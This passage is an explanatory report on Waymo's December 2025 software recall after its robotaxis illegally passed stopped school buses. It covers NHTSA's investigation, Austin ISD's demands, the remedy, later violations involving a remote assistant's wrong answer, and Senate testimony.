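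In its letter of December 3, 2025, a week before Waymo filed the recall report, NHTSA asked the company to explain the failure mechanism, provide the results of all related tests, and describe every relevant design change since March 4, 2020. It also requested video of each incident, along with the path the software had planned and the paths it had predicted for other road users. An investigator could use these to test Waymo's account case by case. If the software predicted, just as the car set off, that a stationary bus would pull away, that would support the filing, whereas a prediction that the bus would stay put would mean the cause was probably something else.

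The public may never see Waymo's answers to NHTSA's questions. NHTSA later asked the company similar questions when it investigated a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, every answer is blank.

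## How investigators and the school district pressed for a recall

Waymo decided to recall its software less than seven weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation. By then, the company had finished updating the cars, Austin ISD had asked it to keep them off the road at the start and end of the school day, and NHTSA had asked whether Waymo planned a recall.

### NHTSA opens its investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 on Friday, October 17, and announced it the following Monday. It estimated that about 2,000 vehicles had the system under investigation. Its tally listed no reports from the manufacturer.

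The agency wanted to know how the cars behaved and how Waymo had designed them to comply with school bus laws. A car may illegally pass a bus because its software malfunctions or because its designers programmed it to proceed when the law requires it to stop. Testing for malfunctions would not reveal a flawed design.

Waymo responded that it already had software fixes in place and would add more, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* The fixes already in place cannot have included the one in the recall, because Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on October 30 to send out that correction as a hotfix and the first cars received it on November 5, according to the company's recall filing. The earlier fixes may have addressed a different problem, such as cars approaching a bus from a poor angle, as in Atlanta.

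On October 29, the day before the committee's decision, Austin ISD's senior counsel wrote to Waymo about the 12 violations then known. The letter may have hurried the committee, but it is unlikely to have prompted the repair, because Waymo says its engineers had found the fault and written the correction earlier that month. The filing doesn't say exactly when they found the fault, so it is unclear whether they began looking before or after NHTSA opened its investigation.

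### Austin ISD asks for a pause

Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on November 5 and, according to the district, assured it that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The rollout had only begun that day, so "in place" was premature if Waymo used those words.

The two sides were still exchanging emails on November 18. On November 20, lawyers for Austin ISD wrote to two of Waymo's in-house counsel, demanding that the company stop operating its driverless cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Those hours add up to more than eight a day and include most of the morning and evening rush. The district wanted the pause to last until Waymo had completed "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. It asked for confirmation by the close of business that day and said it was considering all its legal remedies.

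The district's request was not limited to the areas around schools, although news reports later described it that way. School buses make most of their stops on ordinary streets, so keeping the cars away from school buildings would have prevented few of the violations.

Austin ISD's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating," according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). WSMV reports that the district made its request after a violation in December, but the district's letter is dated November 20. The district may have asked again after the December violation.

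Waymo had not explained its refusal when Reuters' *US probes reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times* (2025) was published on December 4. The next day, Waymo said it had refused because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The district wanted a guarantee that no maker of driving software could honestly give. Vishay Nihalani, a director of product management at Waymo, told ABC News that people should not "expect perfection," Good Morning America reported. But he also said the cars had to follow the rules as well as operate safely.

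The district had a good argument for a pause even without the guarantee. Five violations had come after Waymo's assurances, and losing morning and afternoon rides for a few weeks would have been a minor harm compared with an injured child. But passengers who could not order a Waymo would mostly have gone by car with a human driver, and human drivers pass school buses too. The effect of a pause on the safety of Austin's children therefore depends partly on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. Every car also had the hotfix by November 20, which gave Waymo some reason to think the danger was over, though the violation on December 1 weakened that argument.

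### NHTSA asks about a recall

On November 24, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation and had approved opening PE25013, followed up on the district's letter in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), to Waymo's director of safety and incident management. She asked whether the company had stopped driving during the hours in question or planned to. She also asked whether it had developed or implemented an appropriate software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it.

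Topka's last question followed from NHTSA's 2021 position with Tesla that a safety fix sent over the air needs a recall notice, but she did not order Waymo to do anything. Waymo had finished such a fix a week earlier and had not yet filed a notice. If the company told her that the hotfix had solved the problem, it would have to explain why there was no recall, but if it said there was no fix, it would have more trouble defending its decision to keep the cars on the road.

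NHTSA published the email, but there is no known public copy of a reply. On December 2, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the fault, along with data on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall the software.

### The information request of December 3

The next day, NHTSA sent Waymo a 12-page letter with 12 numbered requests, most of them in several parts. The investigation was almost seven weeks old by then. The Washington Times reported that the agency was starting its evaluation with this letter, which would make the recall look like it came within days of the investigation's start.

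None of the 12 requests asked for a recall. NHTSA wanted the records it would need to judge the problem without relying on Waymo's summary of it. The main requests, apart from those for video, test results and past design changes, were about:

- **Permission to pass.** Waymo had to describe when its software or a remote assistant may decide that a car can go on despite a stopped school bus, and whether this varies by place. It also had to say whether it believed its approach complied with each applicable law, and why.
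- **Encounters.** For every vehicle, NHTSA wanted the number of times it had met a stopped school bus.
- **Individual incidents.** Waymo had to give the time, location and exact software version for each one, along with how it learned of the incident and when the car asked for remote assistance.
- **Restrictions on driving.** NHTSA asked whether Waymo had taken any vehicle off the road or restricted its driving after an incident, and what process could lead it to ground the fleet.
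- **Planned changes.** Waymo had to list any relevant changes it might make to the cars within the next 120 days.

Measuring how often the cars fail requires the number of encounters as well as the number of violations. Twenty violations in 2,000 encounters would be a failure rate of 1 in 100, while 20 in 200,000 would be 1 in 10,000. Neither Austin ISD nor the news media could work out this rate, because bus cameras flag only the cars that pass.

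With the software version for each incident, NHTSA could tell whether a car that passed a bus during the rollout was running the faulty software or the corrected one, which the dates alone would not show.

Waymo had until January 20, 2026, to answer. It could ask for more time, but it still had to send whatever it had by the original deadline. If it withheld a document as legally privileged, it had to identify the document and explain why.

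The daily penalty for failing to answer fully also applied to inaccurate answers. At $27,874 a day, a single violation would have to continue for almost 14 years to reach the $139 million maximum, so the fine alone was a modest threat to a company owned by Alphabet. NHTSA could also ask a court to order Waymo to answer.

There is no known public copy of Waymo's answers. NHTSA's rules let a company claim confidentiality for business information if it also submits a redacted version for the public. In the Santa Monica case, the public version of Waymo's reply was blank.

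In November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened its review of the recall. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency's summary listed eight citations from Austin ISD but marked the number of incidents reported by the manufacturer and the total as confidential. The manufacturer's number was zero when the investigation opened, so the confidential number suggests that Waymo has since reported some school bus incidents to NHTSA.

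### The announcement and the filing

Waymo's Safety Board decided on December 2 to issue a recall, but the company did not announce the decision for three days. On December 4, it did not answer Reuters' question about whether it would issue one. It said only that it had "swiftly implemented software updates" and would keep improving.

Waymo announced the recall late on Friday, December 5. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high safety standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better." Waymo expected to file the notice early the next week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The company still would not suspend service during the hours Austin ISD had named.

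Sources disagree about when Waymo filed its Part 573 report. The report itself and the NTSB both give December 10 as the submission date, but a copy of NHTSA's recall listing, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), gives December 8 as the day the agency received it. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) dates NHTSA's notice to November 8, which must be a mistake, probably for December 8, because Waymo had not yet decided on a recall in early November.

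Both December dates could be right if Waymo filed a first version on Monday, December 8, as it had planned, and a corrected one on Wednesday, December 10. But neither record mentions a correction, so this is only a plausible explanation. December 10 is the safer date to cite because it appears on the filing itself.

### The duty to report

The two days between these dates matter because defect reports have a legal deadline. Under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. The regulations in Part 573 give it five working days from that decision to file its report.

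The start of the five days is debatable. Citing litigation with General Motors in the 1980s, NHTSA has long held that the duty also applies to a company that should have made the determination but did not. Otherwise a company could avoid the deadline by delaying the determination. Waymo's chronology includes three possible start dates.

| Possible starting point | Date | Fifth working day |
|---|---|---|
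| The Field Safety Committee decides to send out the hotfix | October 30 | November 6 |
| Every affected car has the hotfix | November 17 | November 24 |
| The Safety Board decides to recall | December 2 | December 9 |

The report was on time if it was filed on December 8 and a day late if it was filed on December 10, counting from the Safety Board's decision. It was more than a month late on either date if the count starts on October 30.

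The October date is defensible because Waymo's engineers knew by then that the software could send a car past a school bus with its stop arm out. The Field Safety Committee considered the fault serious enough to fix outside the normal release schedule. Nothing in the filing suggests that Waymo learned anything fundamental about it between October and December.

In Waymo's favor, a company may fix a fault quickly without having concluded that it creates an unreasonable risk. On October 30, the committee also began analyzing the "comparative safety risk" of the behavior, which suggests that it had not yet decided whether the risk was unreasonable. Waymo noted in the filing that no collisions had occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, but neither point rules out a safety defect.

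Waymo had also made repairs before reporting its recall over gates and chains, so it evidently counts the reporting deadline from its formal decision to recall. There is no public sign that NHTSA treated either report as late.

### Whether the recall was voluntary

Waymo called the recall "voluntary," and Reuters was still using the word a year later in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

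The recall was voluntary in that Waymo decided on it and NHTSA did not order it. The investigation was still at its first stage, well before the agency can force a recall. Most recalls are voluntary in this sense.

Once Waymo had determined that the software had a safety defect, the law required it to file a report and provide a remedy. NHTSA's standard wording reflects this requirement. When the agency acknowledged a later Waymo recall in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (NHTSA, 2026), it wrote that the company would conduct the recall "pursuant to Federal law."

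The recall also required little of Waymo by December, because every affected car already had the new software. It did not take any cars off the road, although Campus Safety reported that it "ultimately removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road." The pause Austin ISD wanted would have taken cars off the road for part of the day, but Waymo turned it down.

### Whether outside pressure caused it

The documents show that NHTSA opened its investigation because of the Atlanta footage, and that Topka wrote to Waymo because of Austin ISD's letter, which she described in her email. They do not show that her email led to the recall.

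The timing suggests that NHTSA's inquiry prompted the recall. Waymo had still not filed one a week after completing the hotfix. NHTSA then asked about a recall, and Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct one eight days later, despite the Thanksgiving holiday in between. By contrast, Waymo had taken months to report the earlier defect in how its cars handled gates and chains.

Two other explanations fit the same dates. The Safety Board may have decided that a formal response was needed because of the December 1 violation, which happened the day before it met. The risk analysis that began on October 30 may also have been ready by then. The board reviewed figures on human drivers, which could have come from that analysis.

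Waymo decided on the recall on December 2, a day before NHTSA's December 3 information request, so the request cannot have prompted the decision unless the company knew it was coming. The request may still have affected the announcement. NHTSA made its questions public on Thursday, December 4. Waymo avoided Reuters' question about a recall that day, then announced one on Friday evening.

Waymo's filing gives little evidence of whether outside pressure led to the recall. Part 573 requires a manufacturer to list the main events behind its determination. Waymo listed its engineers' work, its two internal decisions and the number of citations, but not NHTSA's investigation, Austin ISD's letters or Topka's email. Someone who read only the filing would think the company had found, fixed and reported the fault without prompting.

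That account is more convincing for the repair than for the recall. Waymo's engineers had written the fix before the district demanded a pause and before NHTSA raised the question of a recall. Waymo decided to report the fault only after both events, although it had known the essential facts for at least a month.

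## What the update changed and which vehicles it covered

Before Waymo's November 2025 update, a car waiting at a school bus could prioritize clearing the way for another vehicle over staying stopped. According to Waymo, the updated software no longer does this while the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. The company installed the update on 3,067 vehicles, all the driverless cars that had run the faulty releases.

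### What the cars now do differently

Either the bus's lamps or its stop arm is enough to keep the car stopped, so the car can still respond correctly when the arm is out of view, as it can be from the right of the bus, or when low sun hides the lamps.

Waymo did not mention any change to the prediction method that had exposed the fault in August. If that method is unchanged, the software may still sometimes wrongly determine that a car is blocking a bus, but the car should no longer drive on as a result. The fix should also keep working if later releases change the prediction method again.

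One drawback is that a car may now stay stopped when it is in the way, for example if an ambulance comes up behind it while children are boarding. Waymo's wording leaves some room for exceptions, because the software must not put moving ahead of "appropriately remaining stationary" and the company did not define "appropriately." Some exceptions are lawful, such as when a bus driver in Texas waves a car through.

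It is also unclear whether the remedy, which refers to "stationary" cars, covers cars that are still slowing down. Waymo described the defect as affecting cars that were "stopped or stopping," and in the first event it tied to the fault, the car slowed to 5 mph and then went on. Read literally, the remedy would not cover that car because it was still moving. Waymo presumably meant to include it, since it cited the event in the same filing as an example of the problem.

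The new priority can help only after a car has recognized the bus and begun to yield, so it does not help when the car fails to detect the signals or a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer. Some of the Austin videos show cars that did not stop at all, so this change could have worked as Waymo described without preventing every violation.

### The undisclosed enhancements

The same release contained "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around stopped school buses, which Waymo mentioned twice in its filing but did not describe. They may have been minor, or they may have included better recognition of lamps and stop arms, which would address some of the other possible causes.

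Waymo disclosed more about a later recall, over cars that drove into freeway construction zones. In the report NHTSA published on it, the company listed other changes besides the main one. For example, the cars would respond better to emergency vehicles in construction zones, and remote assistants could do more to help a car that had entered one.

The lack of detail makes the school bus repair harder to judge, because outsiders could not tell which change had caused any drop in violations after the release, or whether any continued violations meant that the new priority had failed or that a different problem remained. In December, NHTSA requested a design history that would include which vehicles received each change, and whether and when Waymo had withdrawn the earlier version.

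### From diagnosis to deployment

Waymo's engineers wrote the correction in October 2025, and on October 30 the Field Safety Committee decided to send it out as a hotfix. After what Waymo called "successful validation," the first cars received it on November 5 and the last on November 17.

Waymo did not describe how it validated the update. Six days is long enough to simulate many school bus stops but allows little testing at real ones, since at most three full school days fell between the decision and the first installation. Waymo may have done some of the testing earlier, while its engineers were still writing the code. The August release had passed Waymo's normal checks despite the fault, so passing similar checks quickly offered limited reassurance.

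Waymo reduced the risk by updating the cars in stages. If the hotfix caused new problems in the first batch, the company could stop before updating the rest. But this left some cars with the old fault for up to 12 more days.

The 12-day installation was quick by Waymo's standards. The company took seven weeks, from November 7 to December 26, 2024, to install software that made its cars less likely to hit chains and gates, according to its filing on that recall. It took 13 days to install the construction zone software in June 2026.

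Waymo could also have restricted driving to keep its cars away from the hazard until they had the new code, as it did with two other faults in 2026, but its school bus filing lists no such restriction. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of such floods. A month later, seven of its cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day, and the company restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes.

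A restriction would have disrupted service more in the school bus case. Waymo can mark a freeway or a flood-prone road on its maps, but school buses stop all over a city, so the nearest equivalent was the daily pause that Austin ISD wanted. That pause would have helped most between October 30 and November 17, when Waymo knew about the fault and some cars still had it, but the district did not ask for it until November 20.

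### Whether the fix had failed by November 20

In its letter that day, Austin ISD cited the five violations since November 5 as evidence that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required" (quoted in Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*).

The complaint about speed was fair, because Waymo's assurance of November 5 implied that the violations would stop that week. The five violations are weaker evidence that the updates did not work, because all of them happened by November 14, three days before the rollout ended, and there is no public record of which software version each car had.

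In its filing, Waymo tied 12 citations to the recalled fault, the latest from November 14, the same day that a car passed a school bus on South First Street in Austin. Waymo says the fault existed only in software older than the November 5 release. If Waymo matched the citation to the fault correctly and the fix worked, the cited car had not yet received the update. That would be consistent with a rollout still in progress, but whether the fix worked is in dispute. Waymo did not give the software version for each citation, so the filing doesn't show directly whether the cited car had the update.

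The pace of the violations slightly supports the district's position. Austin's cameras recorded 14 violations in the 11 weeks up to November 5, then five in the next nine days. If Waymo had updated its cars at an even rate, about three-quarters of them would have had the hotfix by November 14, and violations should have been falling.

Five is a small number, though, so chance could explain the jump. Waymo may also have started with a small batch of cars or updated Austin's cars late. The 11-week average also includes about four weeks before the faulty release was in wide use, so it understates the pace once most cars had the fault.

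The recall over chains and gates left a similar uncertainty. The collisions Waymo reported to NHTSA in that case continued until December 11, 2024, while the company was still rolling out the software meant to prevent them. Waymo did not specify the software version in that recall either.

The district therefore had good reason to distrust Waymo's assurance, but it could not yet show that the hotfix had failed. The December 1 violation was stronger evidence of failure because it happened after the rollout.

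### What the figure of 3,067 counts

Waymo defined the recall by software version rather than by model and year, as carmakers usually do. It covered every version of the 5th Generation ADS from the August 20, 2025 release up to, but not including, the November 5 release. The "production dates" on the recall form are therefore software release dates, not the dates when Jaguar built the cars. The recall applied to the 3,067 vehicles that had this software and could drive with no one at the wheel.

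Waymo determined the number of recalled cars from its records of each car's software and whether the car could operate without a driver. The recall excluded cars that could not. It covered cars outside Austin and Atlanta, the only cities with published violation counts, because the fault was in the software.

Waymo reported that 100 percent of the vehicles had the defect, not that every vehicle had passed a stopped school bus. The company tied 12 citations to the fault, or about one for every 256 vehicles.

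### Why NHTSA first estimated 2,000

When NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, it estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the 5th Generation ADS. It did not explain the estimate, but it probably came from Waymo's public statements. Waymo had confirmed in September 2025 that its fleet had passed 2,000 vehicles, according to The Next Web (2026). NHTSA did not formally ask Waymo for a list of its vehicles until December 3.

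NHTSA's October figure of 2,000 already covered all vehicles with the 5th Generation ADS, as far as the agency knew. The increase to 3,067 therefore doesn't show that NHTSA had found the fault in a thousand cars it had thought were safe. Waymo was adding cars, and a fleet that has "passed 2,000" may be well above that number.

NHTSA (2026) adopted the higher figure, 3,067, as its estimate of how many vehicles had the same system when it opened its investigation in January 2026 of the Waymo car that had struck a child in Santa Monica. That figure counted the cars affected the previous fall, and it also differs from the 2,895 vehicles in the agency's later review of the recall.

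### Why no one received a notice and no car left the road

Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles, so federal recall rules did not require it to send any recall letters. On the recall form, the company entered "No Owners" and "No Dealers" where a carmaker would give its planned mailing dates.

Owners of ordinary cars need a recall letter because they have to do something, such as book a repair or accept a download, but no one outside Waymo had to do anything for this repair. Passengers, parents and school districts had the most at stake, but they did not own the vehicles and had no right to a recall notice under these rules. They depended on the news media, NHTSA's website and whatever Waymo chose to tell them.

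The recalled cars stayed in service, contrary to what Campus Safety reported. ABC News had reported that they would stay on the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Every affected car had received the hotfix more than two weeks before Waymo announced the recall, although BGR's article said the company had yet to send out the software fixes.

Waymo had installed the remedy on every covered vehicle before it filed the recall, although the word "recall" suggests that a repair is about to begin. NHTSA asks manufacturers for eight quarterly status reports and then three annual ones, as it reminded Waymo in June 2026 about the construction zone recall. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. For the school bus recall, they could have shown 100 percent from the start, whether or not the cars were stopping for buses.

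### Waymo's other recalls

Waymo had issued at least eight recalls by the end of November 2026. The one over construction zones was the sixth, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and two more followed in November. The first two, in 2024, came after Waymo cars hit a towed pickup truck and a utility pole. The table lists the six later recalls.

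| Recall report | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy when Waymo filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | Complete since December 26, 2024 |
| December 2025 | Cars could pass stopped school buses | 3,067 | Complete since November 17, 2025 |
| May 2026 | Cars could slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when cars drove |
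| June 2026 | Cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed | 3,871 | Interim limits on freeway driving; new software on all cars by June 29 |
| November 2026 | Cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving | 4,488 | Interim withdrawal from freeways |
| November 2026 | Cars might not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Complete since November 6, 2026 |

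The number of vehicles rose with nearly every recall because Waymo's fleet was growing and each recall covered most or all of it, so the number is a poor guide to how serious a fault was. The November 2026 recalls appear to cover the whole driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Both 2025 recalls reported repairs that Waymo had already finished. NHTSA confirmed this for the earlier recall in *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), a letter sent the day after Waymo filed its report. In 2026, Waymo filed three of its four recalls before it had a final remedy. It decided on the flood recall four days after the event that prompted it, setting interim limits and leaving the permanent repair for later. NHTSA (2026) then told the company to file an amended report once it could describe the final remedy. Because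 a recall report does not have to wait for a finished repair, Waymo could have reported the school bus fault in October, before the hotfix was ready.

Amended reports may also explain why the school bus recall has two filing dates. NHTSA's June 17 letter acknowledging the construction zone recall lists June 12 as the date of Waymo's report. The public copy is marked as submitted on July 2 and describes software that Waymo finished installing on June 29, so it must be a later version. The dates for the flood recall also differ, with May 1 in NHTSA's letter and May 6 on the public copy. If the school bus report followed the same pattern, the copy dated December 10 is a revision of one filed on December 8.

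Waymo's earlier filing on chains and gates also described the regulator's part in the recall, which the December school bus filing omitted. Waymo began its history of the earlier fault with NHTSA's investigation and the seven collisions the agency had asked about, and wrote that its Safety Board had decided on a recall "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations."

The freeway recalls show that installing a fix on every car does not necessarily end a problem. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the construction zone software by June 29, 2026. Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo made another change on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes, and that within days three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed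 for construction. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

Waymo treated the closed lanes as a new defect and issued a separate recall. The two faults overlap because lanes are often closed for construction, but the second recall covers the 6th Generation ADS as well as the 5th and includes lanes closed for other reasons. For example, police may close a lane with a rolling roadblock, and Rivers reported that a Waymo car had tried to overtake one.

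### The likeness to the police hand signal fault

The other November 2026 recall concerns a fault that looks much like the school bus one. A car would stop when a police officer signaled it to, but might then enter the intersection without permission. The fault affected software released before September 17, 2026, according to a Chinese report on NHTSA's notice, 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

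In both cases, the car stopped as required but set off again before it was allowed to. A driver stopped by an officer's raised hand must wait until the officer waves them on, much as a driver stopped for a school bus must wait until the bus driver turns off the signals.

The hand-signal and school bus faults seem to have different causes. The hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The software may have treated the officer's instruction as over once the officer was out of view. In the school bus fault, the software would rank clearing the way for priority vehicles above the bus's signals, even when those signals were in plain view. Neither Claims Journal nor the Chinese report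 mentions priority vehicles in connection with the hand signals.

The hand signal fault has more in common with Waymo's first explanation of the Atlanta incident, that the car could not detect the bus's lights and stop arm from its position. A car can lose sight of a stop arm behind a passing truck, just as it can lose sight of an officer. To handle both, the software would have to keep the signal in memory and hold the car until it detected a clear release. Waymo has not disclosed whether the "other enhancements" of November 2025 included anything like this for school buses. The one change it described, the new order of priorities, would not help a car that had lost sight of the signal and determined that it could proceed.

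## Violations after the update

On December 1, 2025, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, two weeks after the last car in the fleet had received the corrected software. It was the twentieth violation counted by Austin ISD and the first publicly reported one that could not have involved the old software. Waymo has not said what went wrong. Its recall filing lists 12 citations through November 14. The company may have left out the December 1 violation because it attributed it to a different cause or had not yet received a citation for it.

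### The count reaches 24

By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News. Education Week (2026) put the number at 23 when it reported that the NTSB had opened an investigation on January 23. The lower figure may leave out a case from January 14.

Violations slowed after the update, but not by much. Austin ISD had recorded an average of 1.5 a week in the fall. It recorded five more between November 17, when the rollout ended, and January 14. That period lasted a little over eight weeks, including about three weeks of school holidays, so the rate was roughly one violation per school week. At the fall rate, the district could have expected about eight violations in that time, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in five. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the update helped.

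Waymo had expanded its Austin service area to 140 square miles by mid-January, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. If its cars were meeting more school buses than in the fall, the failure rate per encounter fell more than the weekly count did.

On January 14, the district again asked Waymo to stop driving on school-day mornings and afternoons and said it was still exploring "any and all legal recourse available." Education Week reported that Atlanta's school system had by then made a similar request.

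### Two cars and seven parked buses

In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs Austin ISD's transportation, offered Waymo the use of school buses and a parking lot to test its software. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. For about four hours, district staff did whatever Waymo asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News.

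Neither side has published a list of what the cars recorded. They probably recorded mainly the buses' lights, since Mauricio Peña later told the Senate about collecting data on lighting patterns.

Flashing lamps can be hard for a camera to detect. A strobing lamp is dark for much of each cycle, and a camera that takes pictures at fixed intervals can catch it dark several times in a row. Lamps also look different on camera depending on the bus maker and whether they use bulbs or LEDs. In a parking lot, the crew can switch the signals on and off on request, so engineers know whether the lamps were on at each second of the recording. Engineers can also record the bus from awkward angles, such as the right front corner, from which the Atlanta car approached.

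A parked bus is much less useful for improving how the software decides what to do. The recalled fault depended on predictions about surrounding vehicles, but a bus in an empty lot has no route to resume and no traffic behind it, so there is little to predict. There are also no children crossing, no cars going around the bus, and no need to brake from 35 mph. The seven buses were just over 1 percent of the district's 519, and four hours on one day cover a narrow range of light and weather.

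Nor could a session this short show that a car was safe, because it would probably miss a rare failure.

Waymo was collecting this data about a month after its assurance to the district. The work may have been routine, but it is consistent with the suspicion that some cars were failing to recognize the buses' signals.

### January 12 on East Oltorf Street

The clearest evidence of a different cause comes from an incident the following month. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an Austin ISD bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were strobing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way in the left eastbound through-lane, with a turn lane and one westbound lane between it and the bus. The NTSB has published a preliminary account, based partly on video, of what the car did:

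1. It stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle had done so.
2. It sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No."
4. The car set off again and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out.

There was no crash, although five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, how long the exchange took or how confident the car's software was before it sent the query. The weather was clear and it was daylight, but the sun had risen only about half an hour earlier. An eastbound car would have faced roughly toward it, so glare may have made the lamps hard to see. That might explain both the car's query and the agent's mistake. The explanation would be weaker if the agent could see the stop arms, which are visible without a lamp.

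Two days later, on January 14, a Waymo car passed another Austin ISD bus. The NTSB has disclosed only that this was a 2023 International bus on a special-needs route, whereas the January 12 bus was a 2025 Thomas Built. Nothing published shows whether a remote assistant played a part in the second violation. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) called the January 12 case new when the NTSB described it in March. The district had already announced a January 12 violation in its January 14 statement, so counting both reports would count the same case twice.

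### Why the recall's remedy did not apply

The fix could have been working correctly, because the new order of priorities applies only while a school bus's signals are active, and the agent had told the car that they were not. Once the car accepted the "No," it treated the bus as an ordinary large vehicle stopped on the far side of the street, which any driver may pass.

Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car's software had classified it as blocking anyone. The car set off after receiving an answer to a question about the signals.

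A check of the car's path against traffic law, such as Waymo's onboard validation layer, would also have approved the maneuver if it relied on the agent's answer.

### What could have kept the car stopped

The most direct remedy is better recognition of school bus lamps and stop arms, because the software doesn't need to query a person when it can identify the signals reliably. Some cases will still be unclear, and for those the software needs a sensible way to combine its own observations with the person's answer.

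A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at *a*, and agents answer this question wrongly with probability *e*, whichever way the truth lies. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after the agent has answered "No" is

*a* × *e* / (*a* × *e* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *e*))

If agents are wrong 2 percent of the time, the results are:

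| Car's own estimate that the signals are active | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

An agent who is right 98 percent of the time is very useful when the car can barely detect whether the bus's signals are on. But if the car had already estimated a 99 percent chance that they were on, they are still more likely to be on than off after the agent says they are off. Software that treats every answer from the agent as final would drive on in all three cases.

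A second opinion helps a lot in this example but less in practice, because two agents looking at the same glare-filled picture would tend to make the same mistake. Getting one would take a few more seconds.

The prompt "Is this a school bus with active signals?" also combines two questions, so "No" could mean the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. If Waymo had asked the two questions separately, the car could have checked each answer against what it had detected. For example, a car that had firmly identified a school bus could have disregarded an agent who said it was something else. An "I can't tell" option, which should keep the car stopped, would also be better than a guess.

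Waymo could also limit the effect of an agent's answer. The car might stay stopped for a possible school bus signal until it detected that the bus had left or the signals had ended, and let an agent release it only after a long wait. This would sometimes leave a robotaxi stuck beside a broken-down bus, but holding up traffic is much less harmful than what the law is meant to prevent.

After the answer, the car got a closer view of the front lamps and the two stop arms as it approached the bus, and it could have stopped again. Waymo has not explained why it did not.

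### Questions in the Senate

Peña appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4, 2026, a little over three weeks after the East Oltorf Street incident. Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) discussed Waymo's safety record in detail but did not mention school buses. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, raised the subject and asked what safeguards Waymo had since put in place. Cruz had called the incidents "obviously unacceptable," according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars before Senate*.

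Peña replied that Waymo was evaluating every event and had "already incorporated many changes to our software to dramatically improve our performance." He did not list the changes in the exchange CBS News reported. They may have been the unspecified enhancements in the November update, or later ones. In 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had made a safety fix without a recall notice. If Waymo's changes came later, the same question applies to them, because Waymo had filed no second school bus recall by the end of November 2026. Waymo could answer that the risk was no longer unreasonable and that the later changes were ordinary improvements.

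Peña also said that Waymo's cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters every week. This is one of the few public indications of how often the cars meet a stopped bus, information NHTSA had requested in December. It suggests that failures are uncommon, but it is too vague to give a failure rate because Peña was describing a fleet in six metropolitan areas and the known violations come from two of them.

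Peña's written testimony explains how Waymo approves software. The leads of 12 safety methods evaluate a release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. The board consists of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the co-CEOs. Peña wrote that Waymo issues no software update without this review. If so, the faulty August release, the November hotfix and every later school bus change went through it.

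### Whether the car can refuse bad advice

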